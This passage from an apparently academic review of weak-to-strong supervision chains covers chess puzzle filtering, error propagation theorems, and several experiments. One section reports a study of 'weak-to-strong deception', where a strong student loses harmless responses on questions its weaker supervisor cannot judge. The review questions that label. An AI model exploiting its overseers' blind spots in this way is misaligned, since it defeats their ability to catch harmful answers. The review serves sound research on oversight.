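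The trust function tends to select easy puzzles. In the smallest teacher's pool, the puzzles that passed the filter had lower Lichess ratings on average than randomly chosen ones. Perhaps students learn better from easier puzzles, in which case sorting by difficulty would be enough.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this with a control group of puzzles that had the same mix of ratings as the filtered set but were otherwise chosen at random. The students trained on the teacher's unfiltered labels for them:

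| Puzzles the student trained on | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, with the filter's mix of ratings | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Chosen by the trust function | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |

Easier puzzles account for most of the filter's benefit for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and about a third of it for the 4-billion-parameter one. The two larger students did slightly worse with easier puzzles than with random ones, so the filter's benefit for them must come from something else. The obvious explanation is more accurate labels. The trust function may also select certain kinds of position more often at a given rating, which this control would not detect.

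Some of the labels that look like errors are good moves. Of the labels the filter kept, 4.73% disagreed with the official solution, which is about 2,400 in a training set of 50,000. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to compare the teacher's move with the official one in each of these cases. It often rated the teacher's move as equal or better, and about two-thirds of these teacher moves led to a winning checkmate.

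Lichess's puzzle rules probably explain many of these cases. Lichess chooses positions in which any move other than the solution would leave the player considerably worse off, except when the solution is checkmate in one move. In those puzzles, several moves may give checkmate, and all of them should count as correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues accepted only the official move, so they would have counted any other checkmate as an error. This explains the equally good moves better than it explains the superior ones, which should be rare under Lichess's rule. Some of the apparent improvements may come from differences in how deeply Stockfish searched.

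Replacing the disputed moves with official solutions lowered every student's score, but only by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Given the noise between training runs, this is weak evidence that the disputed moves helped, but better evidence that they did no serious harm.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also analyzed gradients, the directions in which individual examples push a model during training. They measured how much of each gradient lay along a few directions shared by the whole training set. That share was larger for filtered examples than for examples chosen at random or by the teacher's confidence. They suggest that the filtered examples conflict less with one another, so the student learns from them more efficiently. That is plausible, but easy puzzles with similar solutions might produce the same pattern, and the measurement can't show that the pattern causes the higher scores.

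All these checks concern a single step from the smallest teacher. Nobody has reported how many wrong labels pass the filter later in the chain, or how many of them a student repeats when it becomes the teacher. Measuring both would show directly whether filtering stops inherited errors. It would also provide values for mathematical models of a chain, which track how many old errors each student corrects and how many new ones it adds.

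### Trust functions without an answer key

People can train a trust function for chess because they know the solutions, but a chain meant to go beyond human ability would reach tasks without known solutions. For those tasks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose training the function on labels from a different dataset in the same format.

They have some evidence that this works. A trust function trained on one large multiple-choice test and used on five others had an average AUC of 0.92 with the smallest Qwen3 teacher. But the AUC fell to 0.56, close to guessing, when they trained the function on chess and used it on multiple-choice questions. A developer would therefore need labelled examples in the format of every task in the chain, and many tasks given to AI agents have no fixed format.

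Other research on reading correctness from activations suggests that even a shared format may not be enough for a network to work on a new dataset. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) trained similar networks on one dataset at a time, using two 7-billion-parameter models, and found that they worked poorly on other datasets, even when both datasets were multiple-choice. The amount of training data might explain the difference from the results of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who used about 100,000 labelled questions and credit much of their success to that number. *No Answer Needed* (2025) predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. A signal learned on trivia questions carried over to several other datasets but was close to useless for arithmetic word problems, and more trivia examples did not help.

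There is no good reason yet to expect filtering to get easier higher up a chain, where the teachers are larger. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), networks that predict correctness on mathematics problems from activations had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the 14-billion one. But a Brier score can improve just because the larger model gets more answers right. The AUC is less sensitive to this, and in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' mathematics experiments it fell slightly, from 0.83 for a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher to 0.81 for an 8-billion one.

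The designer must also decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues fixed the number in their chess experiments, but they also describe a way to choose a cutoff using a small sample of puzzles with known solutions. Suppose that $n$ labels in the sample score above the cutoff and a share $\hat r$ of them is wrong. For any single cutoff fixed in advance, the true share of wrong labels is then at most

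$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. They wanted at most 10% wrong labels and set $\delta$ to 0.1. Their sample had 3,000 puzzles, of which about 470 passed the cutoff. The square root then comes to about 0.05, so no more than about 5% of those 470 labels could be wrong.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tried up to 3,000 cutoffs and picked one that met the target. After a standard correction for this, the lowest bound they could reach on the share of wrong labels was about 15%. On new puzzles, the actual share did stay below 10%. In a chain, the designer would have to repeat the cutoff selection for each teacher, using known solutions from the task itself.

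The most worrying evidence comes from difficult mathematics. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a trust function on the MATH competition problems and used it to filter a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers to olympiad-level problems. This is close to what a chain beyond human ability would need, since the labels come from easier problems than the ones that matter. Students trained on the filtered answers did well on a separate competition test, with recovery of about 91% to 93%.

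But the filter mostly kept easy problems. The two hardest groups made up two-thirds of the pool (1,847 of 2,749 problems), but only 51 of the teacher's answers to them passed, and only 10 of those were correct. A stronger teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model, did better on these problems, but only 48 of its 110 answers that passed were correct.

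## Smaller experiments on deception, style and video quality

Several studies of other questions have included a chain, or something close to one, as one of many conditions. In two of them, from 2024, each new student was more capable than the model that taught it. Three others repeated the training but kept the student the same size, which helps show how much a chain depends on each model being larger than the last.

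### Mistakes the supervisor cannot see

Developers train assistants toward several goals at once, and the goals can conflict. For example, a model that learns to be more helpful may become more willing to answer harmful requests. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied on which questions a strong student becomes less harmless because of such a conflict. The supervisor can notice failures on questions it understands. They call failures on questions that only the student understands "weak-to-strong deception".

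Each of their examples is a request with two possible responses, and the model has to prefer the harmless one. They trained the student once on weak labels for harmlessness alone, and once on the same labels plus human comparisons that favored the more helpful response. Then they collected the test questions that the student got right without the helpfulness data and wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these lost questions that the strong model knows and the weak model does not:

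$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{lost questions that only the strong model knows}}{\text{all lost questions}}$$

A model counts as knowing a question if, after training on ground truth, it gives the harmless response a probability of at least 75%. If the student loses 200 questions, 60 of which only the strong model knows, the score is 0.3.

One of the lost questions asked for ways to steal electricity. After training on ground truth, the weak model (GPT-2, from 2019) gave the harmless response a probability of 43%, and the strong model (Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters) gave it 99%. When Mistral-7B learned from GPT-2's labels instead, it gave that response 53%, just enough to count as correct. The helpfulness data lowered the probability to 30%, below the threshold.

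"Deception" is a strong word for this, because the score doesn't measure intent and the example has a more ordinary explanation. Weak labels are least reliable on questions the supervisor doesn't know the answer to, so the student learns those answers only weakly, and a competing goal will change them first.

Yang and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to deceive. With stronger students, the deception score grew faster than the share of test questions that only the strong model could answer. But a student can only lose correct answers that it had to begin with, so the share of those answers that it loses would be a better comparison.

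### Adding an intermediate model

The score tended to rise with the gap between the two models, so Yang and colleagues tried putting a third model between them. The weak model labeled examples for the intermediate one, which then labeled examples for Mistral-7B. They tested every available intermediate model for each weak model, one at a time, and added the helpfulness data only in the last step.

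The deception score was consistently lower with an intermediate model, and accuracy also improved. Yang and colleagues show both results only in charts and ran each experiment once, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. They describe the benefit as limited.

The gain in accuracy is a little surprising, because OpenAI's preliminary chains brought no improvement on ChatGPT preference data. Direct supervision may have left more room for improvement in these experiments, where students of the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their own supervisors.

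Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases that the weak model's does not, which makes it harder for the student to deceive in those cases, but they did not test this. They still used the original weak model to decide which questions count as unknown, so the lower score did not result from switching to a more knowledgeable judge.

The same data would allow a simple test of the explanation. Of the questions that the strong model can answer and the weak one can't, the intermediate model can answer only some. If the explanation is right, the chain should mainly prevent losses on the questions the intermediate model can answer.

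Even then, "harder to deceive" would be a misleading description, because the intermediate model can help only through the labels it gives examples before the student trains on them. It never checks what the student does afterwards.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues kept only the labels that were correct and that the weak model was confident about. This did not reduce the deception score, which fits this reading and shows that wrong labels can't be the whole problem. The filter removes the questions on which the student needs better supervision, and an intermediate model can supply labels for some of them. Filtering in the chess chain raises the same concern.

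### Learning a style without the errors

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a student model could learn a style from weaker models without losing accuracy. The small models answered 100 general questions in the style of a pirate, often with factual mistakes.

Direct supervision did this badly. One teacher, Falcon-7B, wrote that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, but Paul Newman played him. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then trained on Falcon's answers. Before the training, it listed "conduct" and "construct" when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct". Afterwards, it said in pirate language that it would come up with some, but gave none.

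In the chain, the small model taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, which taught GPT-4o mini, a more capable OpenAI model. Somerstep and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training GPT-4o mini:

- **Refinement:** The strong model sees a few of the weak answers in its prompt, writes new answers to the remaining questions, and then trains on what it wrote.
- **Mixed answers:** The strong model trains on every question twice, once with the weak answer and once with its own. This is a stand-in for OpenAI's confidence loss, which outside users could not apply to these models.

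GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. The questions came from short versions of the benchmarks TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions. Each cell gives the content score, then the style score.

| Weak teacher | Chain, TruthfulQA | Chain, AlpacaEval | Refinement, TruthfulQA | Refinement, AlpacaEval | Mixed answers, TruthfulQA | Mixed answers, AlpacaEval |
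|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.79 / 8.42 | 6.14 / 8.65 | 7.33 / 7.99 | 8.08 / 6.71 | 7.92 / 2.38 | 8.58 / 2.42 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.29 / 8.47 | 7.03 / 8.31 | 7.07 / 7.70 | 8.12 / 6.26 | 6.45 / 5.65 | 8.33 / 3.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.12 / 7.87 | 4.59 / 7.30 | 7.07 / 7.85 | 8.26 / 5.74 | 7.18 / 3.57 | 8.26 / 2.74 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.88 / 4.49 | 3.19 / 3.66 | 7.58 / 5.70 | 8.20 / 4.10 | 6.14 / 3.57 | 7.41 / 2.84 |

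With three of the four teachers, the chain produced the most convincing pirate style. But its content scores were 1.1 to 5.0 points lower than those of refinement, which generally kept content close to the level of the untrained student. With Falcon as the teacher, the chain did worse than refinement on style as well.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that the chain reduces the loss of accuracy somewhat, but that too much of the loss remains. They show results for direct supervision only in charts, so readers cannot work out from the table how much the extra step helped.

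Their mathematical model explains why finetuning on weak answers has this problem. On average, the finetuned student ends up at a weighted average of its teacher and its own original behavior:

$$\frac{1}{1+\eta}\,(\text{teacher}) + \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,(\text{original student})$$

$\eta$ sets how strongly training holds the student to its original behavior. With a smaller $\eta$, the student picks up more of both the style and the errors. The mixed-answers method works like a larger $\eta$ and, as expected, scores well on content but poorly on style. An intermediate model also passes on a mix of style and errors. Refinement avoids this tradeoff because the strong model takes only the style from the weak answers and supplies the facts itself.

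The content scores somewhat overstate the damage to factual accuracy. GPT-4o was instructed to grade content on helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail as well as accuracy, so a correct but thin answer would also lose points. It is also unclear whether the models get larger along this chain. OpenAI has not published the size of either student, and GPT-4o mini could be the smaller one despite being more capable.

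Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the student beats its untrained version. The recovery measure used for the 2026 chess chain is based on the same idea. On content, this chain falls well short of that standard.

### Video quality over three rounds

In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how good a video looks to viewers. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts videos in the same order as human raters and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

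The first teachers were five existing models trained on human ratings. Four had between 30 million and 122 million parameters. The fifth had 8.2 billion, slightly more than the student's 8.1 billion, so "weak" refers to the teachers' ability and not necessarily their size.

A single step already worked fairly well. Students trained on 27,000 videos labeled by one teacher roughly matched their teachers on familiar kinds of video. On unfamiliar kinds, such as gaming clips, they did about 6% better than their teachers on average.

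Cao and colleagues then ran three rounds, in which the student learned to say which of two videos looked better:

1. The student trained on 500,000 pairs. For half of them, the label came from the average score of the five teachers. The other half were copies of the same video with different amounts of artificial damage, such as blur or compression, so the correct order was known in advance.
2. The trained student became a teacher and helped to label 100,000 new pairs for the next round. Cao and colleagues chose hard ones. Some were damaged pairs that the student had put in the wrong order. Others were ordinary pairs for which the student saw a large difference and an earlier teacher saw almost none, or the reverse.
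3. They repeated this with another 100,000 pairs.

On familiar videos, the rank correlation rose from 0.857 after the first round to 0.860 and then 0.865. The improvement was larger on unfamiliar videos, where the second round brought the correlation to 0.722. When Cao and colleagues replaced the hard pairs in that round with random ones, the correlation reached only 0.669. When they kept the hard pairs but didn't use the student's updated labels, it was 0.657. This last result makes sense, since the student and the old teachers disagree on many of the hard pairs, and the old labels are most likely to be wrong there.

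Cao and colleagues give only one size for the student, so it apparently does not grow between rounds. Its improvement must come from the data, some of which does not depend on the teacher. In each later round, 15,000 of the 100,000 new pairs were artificially damaged videos with known answers.

These pairs may matter more than their number suggests. Cao and colleagues report relative gains on three benchmarks: 31% on high-frame-rate videos, 21% on compressed 4K videos, and 8% on ordinary user-made clips. The first two benchmarks test frame rate and compression, and the artificial damage included dropped frames and compression. The rounds therefore don't show how far a student could get on labels from models alone.

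### Teachers and students that train each other

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) also kept every model at its original size, but updated the teachers along with the student. The student was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and its three teachers had 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The task was to give users helpful and harmless answers.

In each round, the teachers answered a set of requests, and the student trained toward whichever answer it found most predictable. Each teacher also trained toward the student's answers. All the models trained away from bad answers from separate copies that the researchers had trained to misbehave. The updated models then began the next round.

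An independent reward model scored the results. Averaged over three datasets, ordinary finetuning on weak labels scored 49.41, and the three rounds of MACPO scored 59.47, 67.35 and 67.85. Scores had nearly stopped improving by the third round. Some of the improvement over ordinary finetuning comes from the student's own bad answers, since leaving them out lowered its scores substantially.

Several variations show what kept the student improving:

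- With only one teacher, the student began to get worse after the second round on all three datasets.
- With teachers that stayed fixed after their initial training, it did worse than with teachers that kept learning.
- When the student used its own answers as the good examples, its performance fell from the second round onward.

Two rival methods that train a model on its own output also declined. SPIN dropped from 51.62 to 46.02 in its second round, and self-rewarding rose from 54.96 to 56.57 before falling to 55.62.

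### A student that trains on its own labels

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested letting the student become its own teacher. They used eight datasets, covering skills such as mathematics, planning and fact-checking, and three pairs of models: 0.5 billion parameters teaching 1.8 billion, 1.8 billion teaching 4 billion, and 4 billion teaching 7 billion. They tested each pair separately rather than linking them in a chain.

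After training on the weak labels, each strong student relabeled the same questions, and a second version of the student trained on the new labels. The second version got fewer questions right than the first. Mixing the weak labels with the student's own worked better than using the student's labels alone, but not as well as using the weak labels alone.

This happened even though the student was more accurate than its weak teacher. Training on the more accurate labels produced a worse student, presumably because the student had little left to learn from its own answers.

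Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence. The first student had replaced some of its teacher's correct labels with its own wrong answers, and training on those answers made the mistakes harder to undo. They also found that the student's labels were less varied than the weak labels. Reusing the same questions probably made the problem worse, and EleutherAI's relabeling experiment didn't help its student either.

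Refinement on the pirate task is only an apparent exception. The strong model trained on its own answers there too, but it wrote them from prompts that contained examples by the weak teacher, so the answers carried information about the style that the strong model would not have produced alone.

### Does the student have to grow?

A student can improve over several rounds without getting larger, as the video model and the MACPO student both did. The 2026 mathematics chains used a larger model at every step and still did worse than direct supervision, so increasing model size isn't enough to make a chain worthwhile.

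The better predictor is whether each round gives the student new information. In MACPO, that information came from other models, and in the video study it came partly from damaged videos with known answers. When the student had only its own labels, it stalled or got worse.

In a growing chain, each larger model adds new knowledge from its pretraining. This is an advantage for tasks that people cannot check, because it requires no new correct answers. A student of fixed size needs another source of new knowledge, and MACPO's small gain in the third round suggests that a fixed group of models can run out of things to teach each other.

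Separating the effect of increasing model size from the effect of extra rounds would take three conditions with the same models and data. In the first, a small model teaches a medium one, which teaches a large one. In the second, the small model teaches the large one, which then labels new examples for a fresh copy of itself. In the third, the small model supervises the large one directly, with no further rounds. If increasing model size matters, the chain with the medium model should beat the one that uses the large model twice. Yang and colleagues compared a chain of increasingly large models with direct supervision, and Zhou and colleagues compared self-labeling with direct supervision, but on different tasks and with different models.

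| Task | Chain or repeated training | Gain over direct supervision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring harmless responses | Small model → intermediate model → Mistral-7B | Lower deception score and higher accuracy, shown only in charts | Single runs, untested explanation |
| Pirate style | Small model → GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o mini | Some protection of content, size unclear | Content 1.1 to 5.0 points below refinement |
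| Video quality | Five teachers → student of fixed size, three rounds | Rank correlation on familiar videos up from 0.857 after one round to 0.865 after three | Each round adds pairs with known answers |
| Helpful and harmless answers | Three small teachers and a 70-billion-parameter student train each other, three rounds | Average score up from 49.41 to 67.85 | Training against bad answers explains part of the gain |
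| Eight language skills | Strong student relabels its own training data | Loss instead of gain | Same questions reused |

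## Mathematical results on how errors shrink or grow along a chain

The chains in these experiments had too few steps to show whether errors would keep shrinking in a longer chain. Simple arithmetic and a handful of theorems help with that question, although most of the theorems cover only a single step.

### Accuracy from step to step

The numbers in this example are invented. Let $a_0$ be the first supervisor's accuracy and $a_k$ the accuracy of the student trained in step $k$. That student has a ceiling of $C_k$, and the step has a PGR of $r_k$. From the definition of PGR,

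$$a_k = a_{k-1} + r_k\,(C_k - a_{k-1})$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 20% and three students in a chain have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If PGR is 0.5 at every step, the students reach 30%, 45% and 62.5%. With direct supervision, the largest student reaches 32% if the wide gap lowers PGR to 0.2, and 50% if PGR stays at 0.5. By this arithmetic, a chain should help even when PGR does not depend on the gap, whereas Burns and colleagues suggested that chains help where PGR falls as the gap widens.

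The chain leaves a smaller gap than direct supervision because it halves most of the gap more than once. Direct supervision halves the 60-point gap once, which leaves 30 points. The chain halves the first 20 points three times, the next 20 twice and the last 20 once, which leaves 2.5 + 5 + 10 = 17.5 points.

The advantage is largest at middling values of PGR:

| PGR at every step | Direct supervision | Chain | Gain in points |
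|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.0% | 31.2% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 74.0% | 77.8% | 3.8 |

A chain gains little over direct supervision when PGR is low, because each step adds little, or when PGR is high, because direct supervision already recovers most of the gap. Low PGR may explain why chains produced no measurable improvement in reward modeling, where PGR was about 0.1. With a narrower range of abilities, such as a supervisor at 60% and ceilings of 65%, 70% and 75%, a PGR of 0.1 gives 62.8% for the chain and 61.5% for direct supervision. A preliminary experiment could easily miss a difference of 1.3 points.

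Low PGR can't explain the results on language tasks, though, because PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. At that level the formula predicts a clear gain, but the measured gain was small. The 2026 mathematics chains even ended below direct supervision. Some part of the formula must be wrong for these tasks, most likely its assumption that equally accurate teachers are equally good, even if one of them has inherited errors to pass on.

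This is a conjecture, and testing it directly would require two teachers with the same accuracy but different training. The effect would not have to be large to cancel the benefit of a chain. In the example with ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%, the first step could keep its PGR of 0.5 because its teacher was trained on ground truth. If PGR in the two later steps dropped to 0.28, the chain would end at 50%, the same as direct supervision.

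### Old errors and new errors

A more detailed calculation follows the errors themselves. Consider a task with yes-or-no answers, in which a supervisor gets a share $e$ of the questions wrong. Its student corrects a share $c$ of those errors and spoils a share $d$ of the right answers. The student's error rate is then

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-c)\,e + d\,(1-e)$$

If $c$ and $d$ stay the same at every step, the error rate settles at $d/(c+d)$. With a starting error of 40%, $c = 0.3$ and $d = 0.05$, it falls to 31%, 25% and 21% over the first three steps, and approaches 14% in a very long chain. A later student can repair an earlier mistake, unlike in models where one failed overseer ruins everything after it. But a step raises the error rate if the supervisor starts below the 14% limit. A supervisor with an error rate of 10% would produce a student with 11.5%.

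Two steps with the same PGR can therefore lead to very different results later in the chain. In the earlier example, both students raised the number of correct answers from 60 to 70, but one fixed 10 mistakes while the other fixed 25 and spoiled 15 correct answers. If every later step repeats the same rates, the first chain reaches 77.5 correct answers after the next step and could in principle approach 100, while the second reaches only about 71 and can never get much higher.

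Keeping $c$ constant is probably too optimistic. The errors that survive a step are the ones a student found easy to copy, and the next student will probably find them easy to copy too. Suppose half of the original errors are scattered and half are systematic, and each student corrects 60% of the scattered errors it inherits but none of the systematic ones. The first student still corrects 30% of all errors, but the second corrects only 17% of the errors it inherits and the third 8%, because a growing share of them are systematic.

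The result is worse if students also add systematic errors of their own. The table shows the error rate in percent for three versions of the calculation, all with $d = 0.05$.

| After step | All errors equally easy to correct | Half of the original errors systematic | Half of the new errors systematic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
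| 3 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 26.4 | 30.2 |

In the middle version, the error rate stops falling near 26%, and in the last one it starts to rise after two steps. The first step is the same in all three, so an experiment with a single supervisor and student can't show which version is closest to reality, however precisely it measures PGR. Researchers would have to compare answers question by question over several steps.

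### Which errors a student corrects

According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), whether a student copies a supervisor's error depends on how the supervisor labels similar examples. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but labels most paraphrases of it correctly. A student that usually gives a text and its paraphrases the same answer can't reproduce the error without getting many of the paraphrases wrong, so training on all the labels favors the right answer.

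Lang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about each class of examples, such as all the negative reviews. It uses three quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the share of the class that the supervisor labels wrongly.
- $D$ is the share on which the trained student disagrees with the supervisor.
- $x$ is the expansion, which measures how closely the correctly and wrongly labelled examples are connected. If $x$ is 0.8, then a large set containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones.

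For a student that always gives neighbouring examples the same answer, and with some further conditions, the error rate is at most

$$D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x\right)$$

Without expansion, the limit is $D + \alpha$, which is never lower than the supervisor's error rate. With high expansion and a student that fits most of the labels, the limit can be much lower. The full version of the theorem adds a term for examples on which the student is inconsistent.

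They tested the theory on IMDb film reviews with a crude supervisor, a rule that compares how often "incredible" and "horrible" occur. The student was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The student's figures below are the worst of five training runs, and the limit comes from a tighter version of the formula.

| True class | Wrong weak labels | Student disagrees with labels | Expansion | Limit on student's errors | Student's actual errors |
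|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student removed most of the errors on negative reviews and made slightly more errors than its supervisor on positive ones. These figures give rough values for $c$ and $d$, if the worst disagreement and the worst error came from the same run. On negative reviews, the student corrected about 86% of the wrong labels and spoiled 3% of the right ones. On positive reviews, it corrected 41% and spoiled 23%. If later students corrected and spoiled labels at the same rates, errors would settle near 3% on negative reviews and 36% on positive ones, so a second step would change little.

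The student's representation matters as much as the labels do. A student that only counts words could give large weights to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignore everything else. It would then fit the weak labels perfectly, including every mistake.

The theory covers only one step, but it gives a plausible reason for $c$ to fall along a chain. Isolated errors have many correctly labelled neighbours, so the first student should remove most of them. The remaining errors would lie where the supervisor also mislabelled most of the neighbours. The next student would then have few correct labels nearby to learn from, unless its own pretraining gives those examples different neighbours. For instance, a larger model might recognize that two similar-looking chess positions need different moves, and so not treat them as neighbours.

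### A limit on what a whole chain can achieve

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about entire chains. The models are two-layer networks. The first layer computes random features using fixed weights, and training adjusts only the second layer. A wider network has more random features and is therefore the stronger model.

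Each network outputs a number, and its loss is the average squared distance from the correct number, on a scale where always answering zero gives a loss of 1. The first teacher fits the correct answers as well as its features allow and has a loss of $L$. Every student starts from zero and trains on the previous model's outputs. However long the chain is, and whatever features the students have, the final loss is at least

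$$\left(1-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{L^2}{4}$$

The limit has a geometric explanation. The correct answers can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, and each model's outputs as another arrow from the same starting point. A model's loss is the squared distance between the tip of its arrow and the tip of the correct one. The first teacher's arrow is as close to the correct one as its features allow, so by Pythagoras' theorem its length is $\sqrt{1-L}$. A student that starts from zero and trains toward its teacher's arrow never ends up with a longer one, so no arrow in the chain is longer than the first teacher's. The final arrow is therefore at least $1-\sqrt{1-L}$ away from the correct one, and the final loss is at least $(1-\sqrt{1-L})^2$.

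If the first teacher's loss $L$ is 0.1, a chain can't get below 0.0026. For a single student, Medvedev and colleagues prove a higher minimum of $3L^2/4$, or 0.0075. A chain might therefore do better than direct supervision, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, describe a single step from teacher to student more precisely, using an approximation that closely matches their simulations. In this approximation, the student's loss is never lower than the square of the teacher's, so a loss of 0.1 can fall to 0.01 at best. For a target made of a single type of pattern, the student gets within a constant factor of this limit if training stops at the right time.

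This improvement does not repeat at the second step, because the first student's arrow is already shorter than its teacher's and later students can't restore the lost length. If it did repeat, the error would fall to 0.0001, but no chain can get below 0.0026.

The right time to stop also depends on the target. The student learns the simpler patterns in the labels first and most of the teacher's errors later. If the target combines a strong simple pattern with a faint complicated one, the student may start copying the teacher's errors on the strong pattern before it has learned the faint one. In one such case, Oliveira and Paquette show that the best possible loss scales with the teacher's loss to the power 5/3 instead of 2.

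The problem is more serious when the teacher is too small to learn the faint pattern. The student can remove the teacher's errors on the simple pattern, but it cannot recover the faint one, no matter when its training stops. Adding more students trained from zero is unlikely to help, since all their labels derive from the same teacher.

These results leave out pretraining, which is supposed to make a larger language model useful in a chain. A pretrained student does not start from zero and may already have learned what its teacher did not, so the limit does not apply to it. The limit also concerns squared loss rather than accuracy. Halving every output does not change any yes-or-no answer, and rounding the labels to yes or no before the next step restores their size. Nobody appears to have proved when a chain of increasingly large pretrained models beats direct supervision.

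### Small steps when the data change

The closest theory of many successive steps comes from a different problem, in which the data change gradually and the model stays the same size. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gives the example of classifying American high-school portraits by gender. A classifier trained on labelled photos from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on photos from that period but only 75% accurate on those from 1969 to 1973.

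Self-training directly on the newest photos raised accuracy only to 77%. Gradual self-training, which works through the photos in order of date, raised it to 84%. In this method, the classifier labels a slightly newer batch, a new version trains on those labels, and that version labels the next batch.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the difference can be much larger. In their example, the data change in two small steps, after which a classifier that was perfect at the start gets every example wrong. Self-training directly on the final data doesn't help, because every label the classifier assigns is wrong. If the steps are small enough, the old classifier labels most of each new batch correctly, and the next classifier can learn from those labels.

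Their guarantee for gradual self-training deteriorates quickly, however. They use a loss between 0 and 1 that also penalizes right answers given with low confidence. With unlimited unlabelled data, and an initial loss $\alpha_0$ no better than the best achievable at each later stage, the loss after $T$ steps is at most

$$\beta^{\,T+1}\alpha_0, \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

Here $\rho$ is how far the data move in one step, and $1/R$ is the margin targeted in training between the examples and the boundary separating the two classes. If the data move a fifth of this margin at each step, $\beta$ is 2.5, and an initial loss of 1% could grow to 39% in three steps. Smaller moves reduce $\beta$, but never below 2, so dividing the same change into very many tiny steps makes this guarantee worse.

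Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows exponentially, rising from 1% to at least 16% after ten steps, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. These are worst cases. If the two classes can be separated perfectly, a perfect initial classifier stays perfect with unlimited data. If the data in each class follow a bell curve, a nearly optimal initial classifier can even lead to an optimal final one.

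Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a limit that grows much more slowly, under different assumptions about the classifiers, the loss and the way the data move. If the initial error is $\varepsilon_0$, each step has $n$ unlabelled examples and the data move an average distance $\Delta$ per step, the final error is at most

$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

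The symbols $O$ and $\tilde{O}$ hide constants, and $\tilde{O}$ also hides logarithms. Each step now adds a roughly fixed amount of error instead of multiplying the initial error. The term $T\Delta$ is the total distance travelled, which stays the same when a designer divides a fixed route into more steps. As the number of steps increases, the term $T/\sqrt{n}$ grows because every step has its own sampling error, while the last term shrinks because there is more data. Together the terms imply a best number of steps, and Wang and colleagues also found one in their experiments. They cite 2021 work by Abnar and colleagues in which a relatively large number of steps was useful.

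This limit shows that small steps need not be disastrous, but it doesn't show that they help. Wang and colleagues also prove that a fixed classifier's error can change at most in proportion to how far the data move, so a classifier that never adapts has a similar limit, $\varepsilon_0 + O(T\Delta)$. The evidence that gradual steps are better comes from the experiments and from the constructed example of Kumar and colleagues.

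In a supervision chain, the model changes at each step, but the questions can come from the same source. A weak supervisor makes mistakes because it lacks ability, whereas the old classifier in gradual self-training makes them because the data has changed. Each new model in a chain also has its own pretraining, which the theorems don't account for. Their formulas therefore can't predict how fast errors would grow along a chain. If the questions also got harder at each step, the chain would have both sources of error.

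Two of the practical findings may still carry over. In the portraits experiment, the accuracy of gradual self-training dropped from 84% to 77% without regularization, which here means a constraint that keeps the classifier's weights small. Without this constraint, a new classifier can fit its labels by giving the same answers as the old one, so the steps accomplish nothing.

Kumar and colleagues also found that gradual self-training did not help in an experiment where the share of strongly rotated images of handwritten digits grew from batch to batch. The batches mixed these with barely rotated digits, instead of all the digits being turned a little further each time. An intermediate model might likewise be of little use if it is halfway in size but not in what it can do.

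### How different the teacher and student should be

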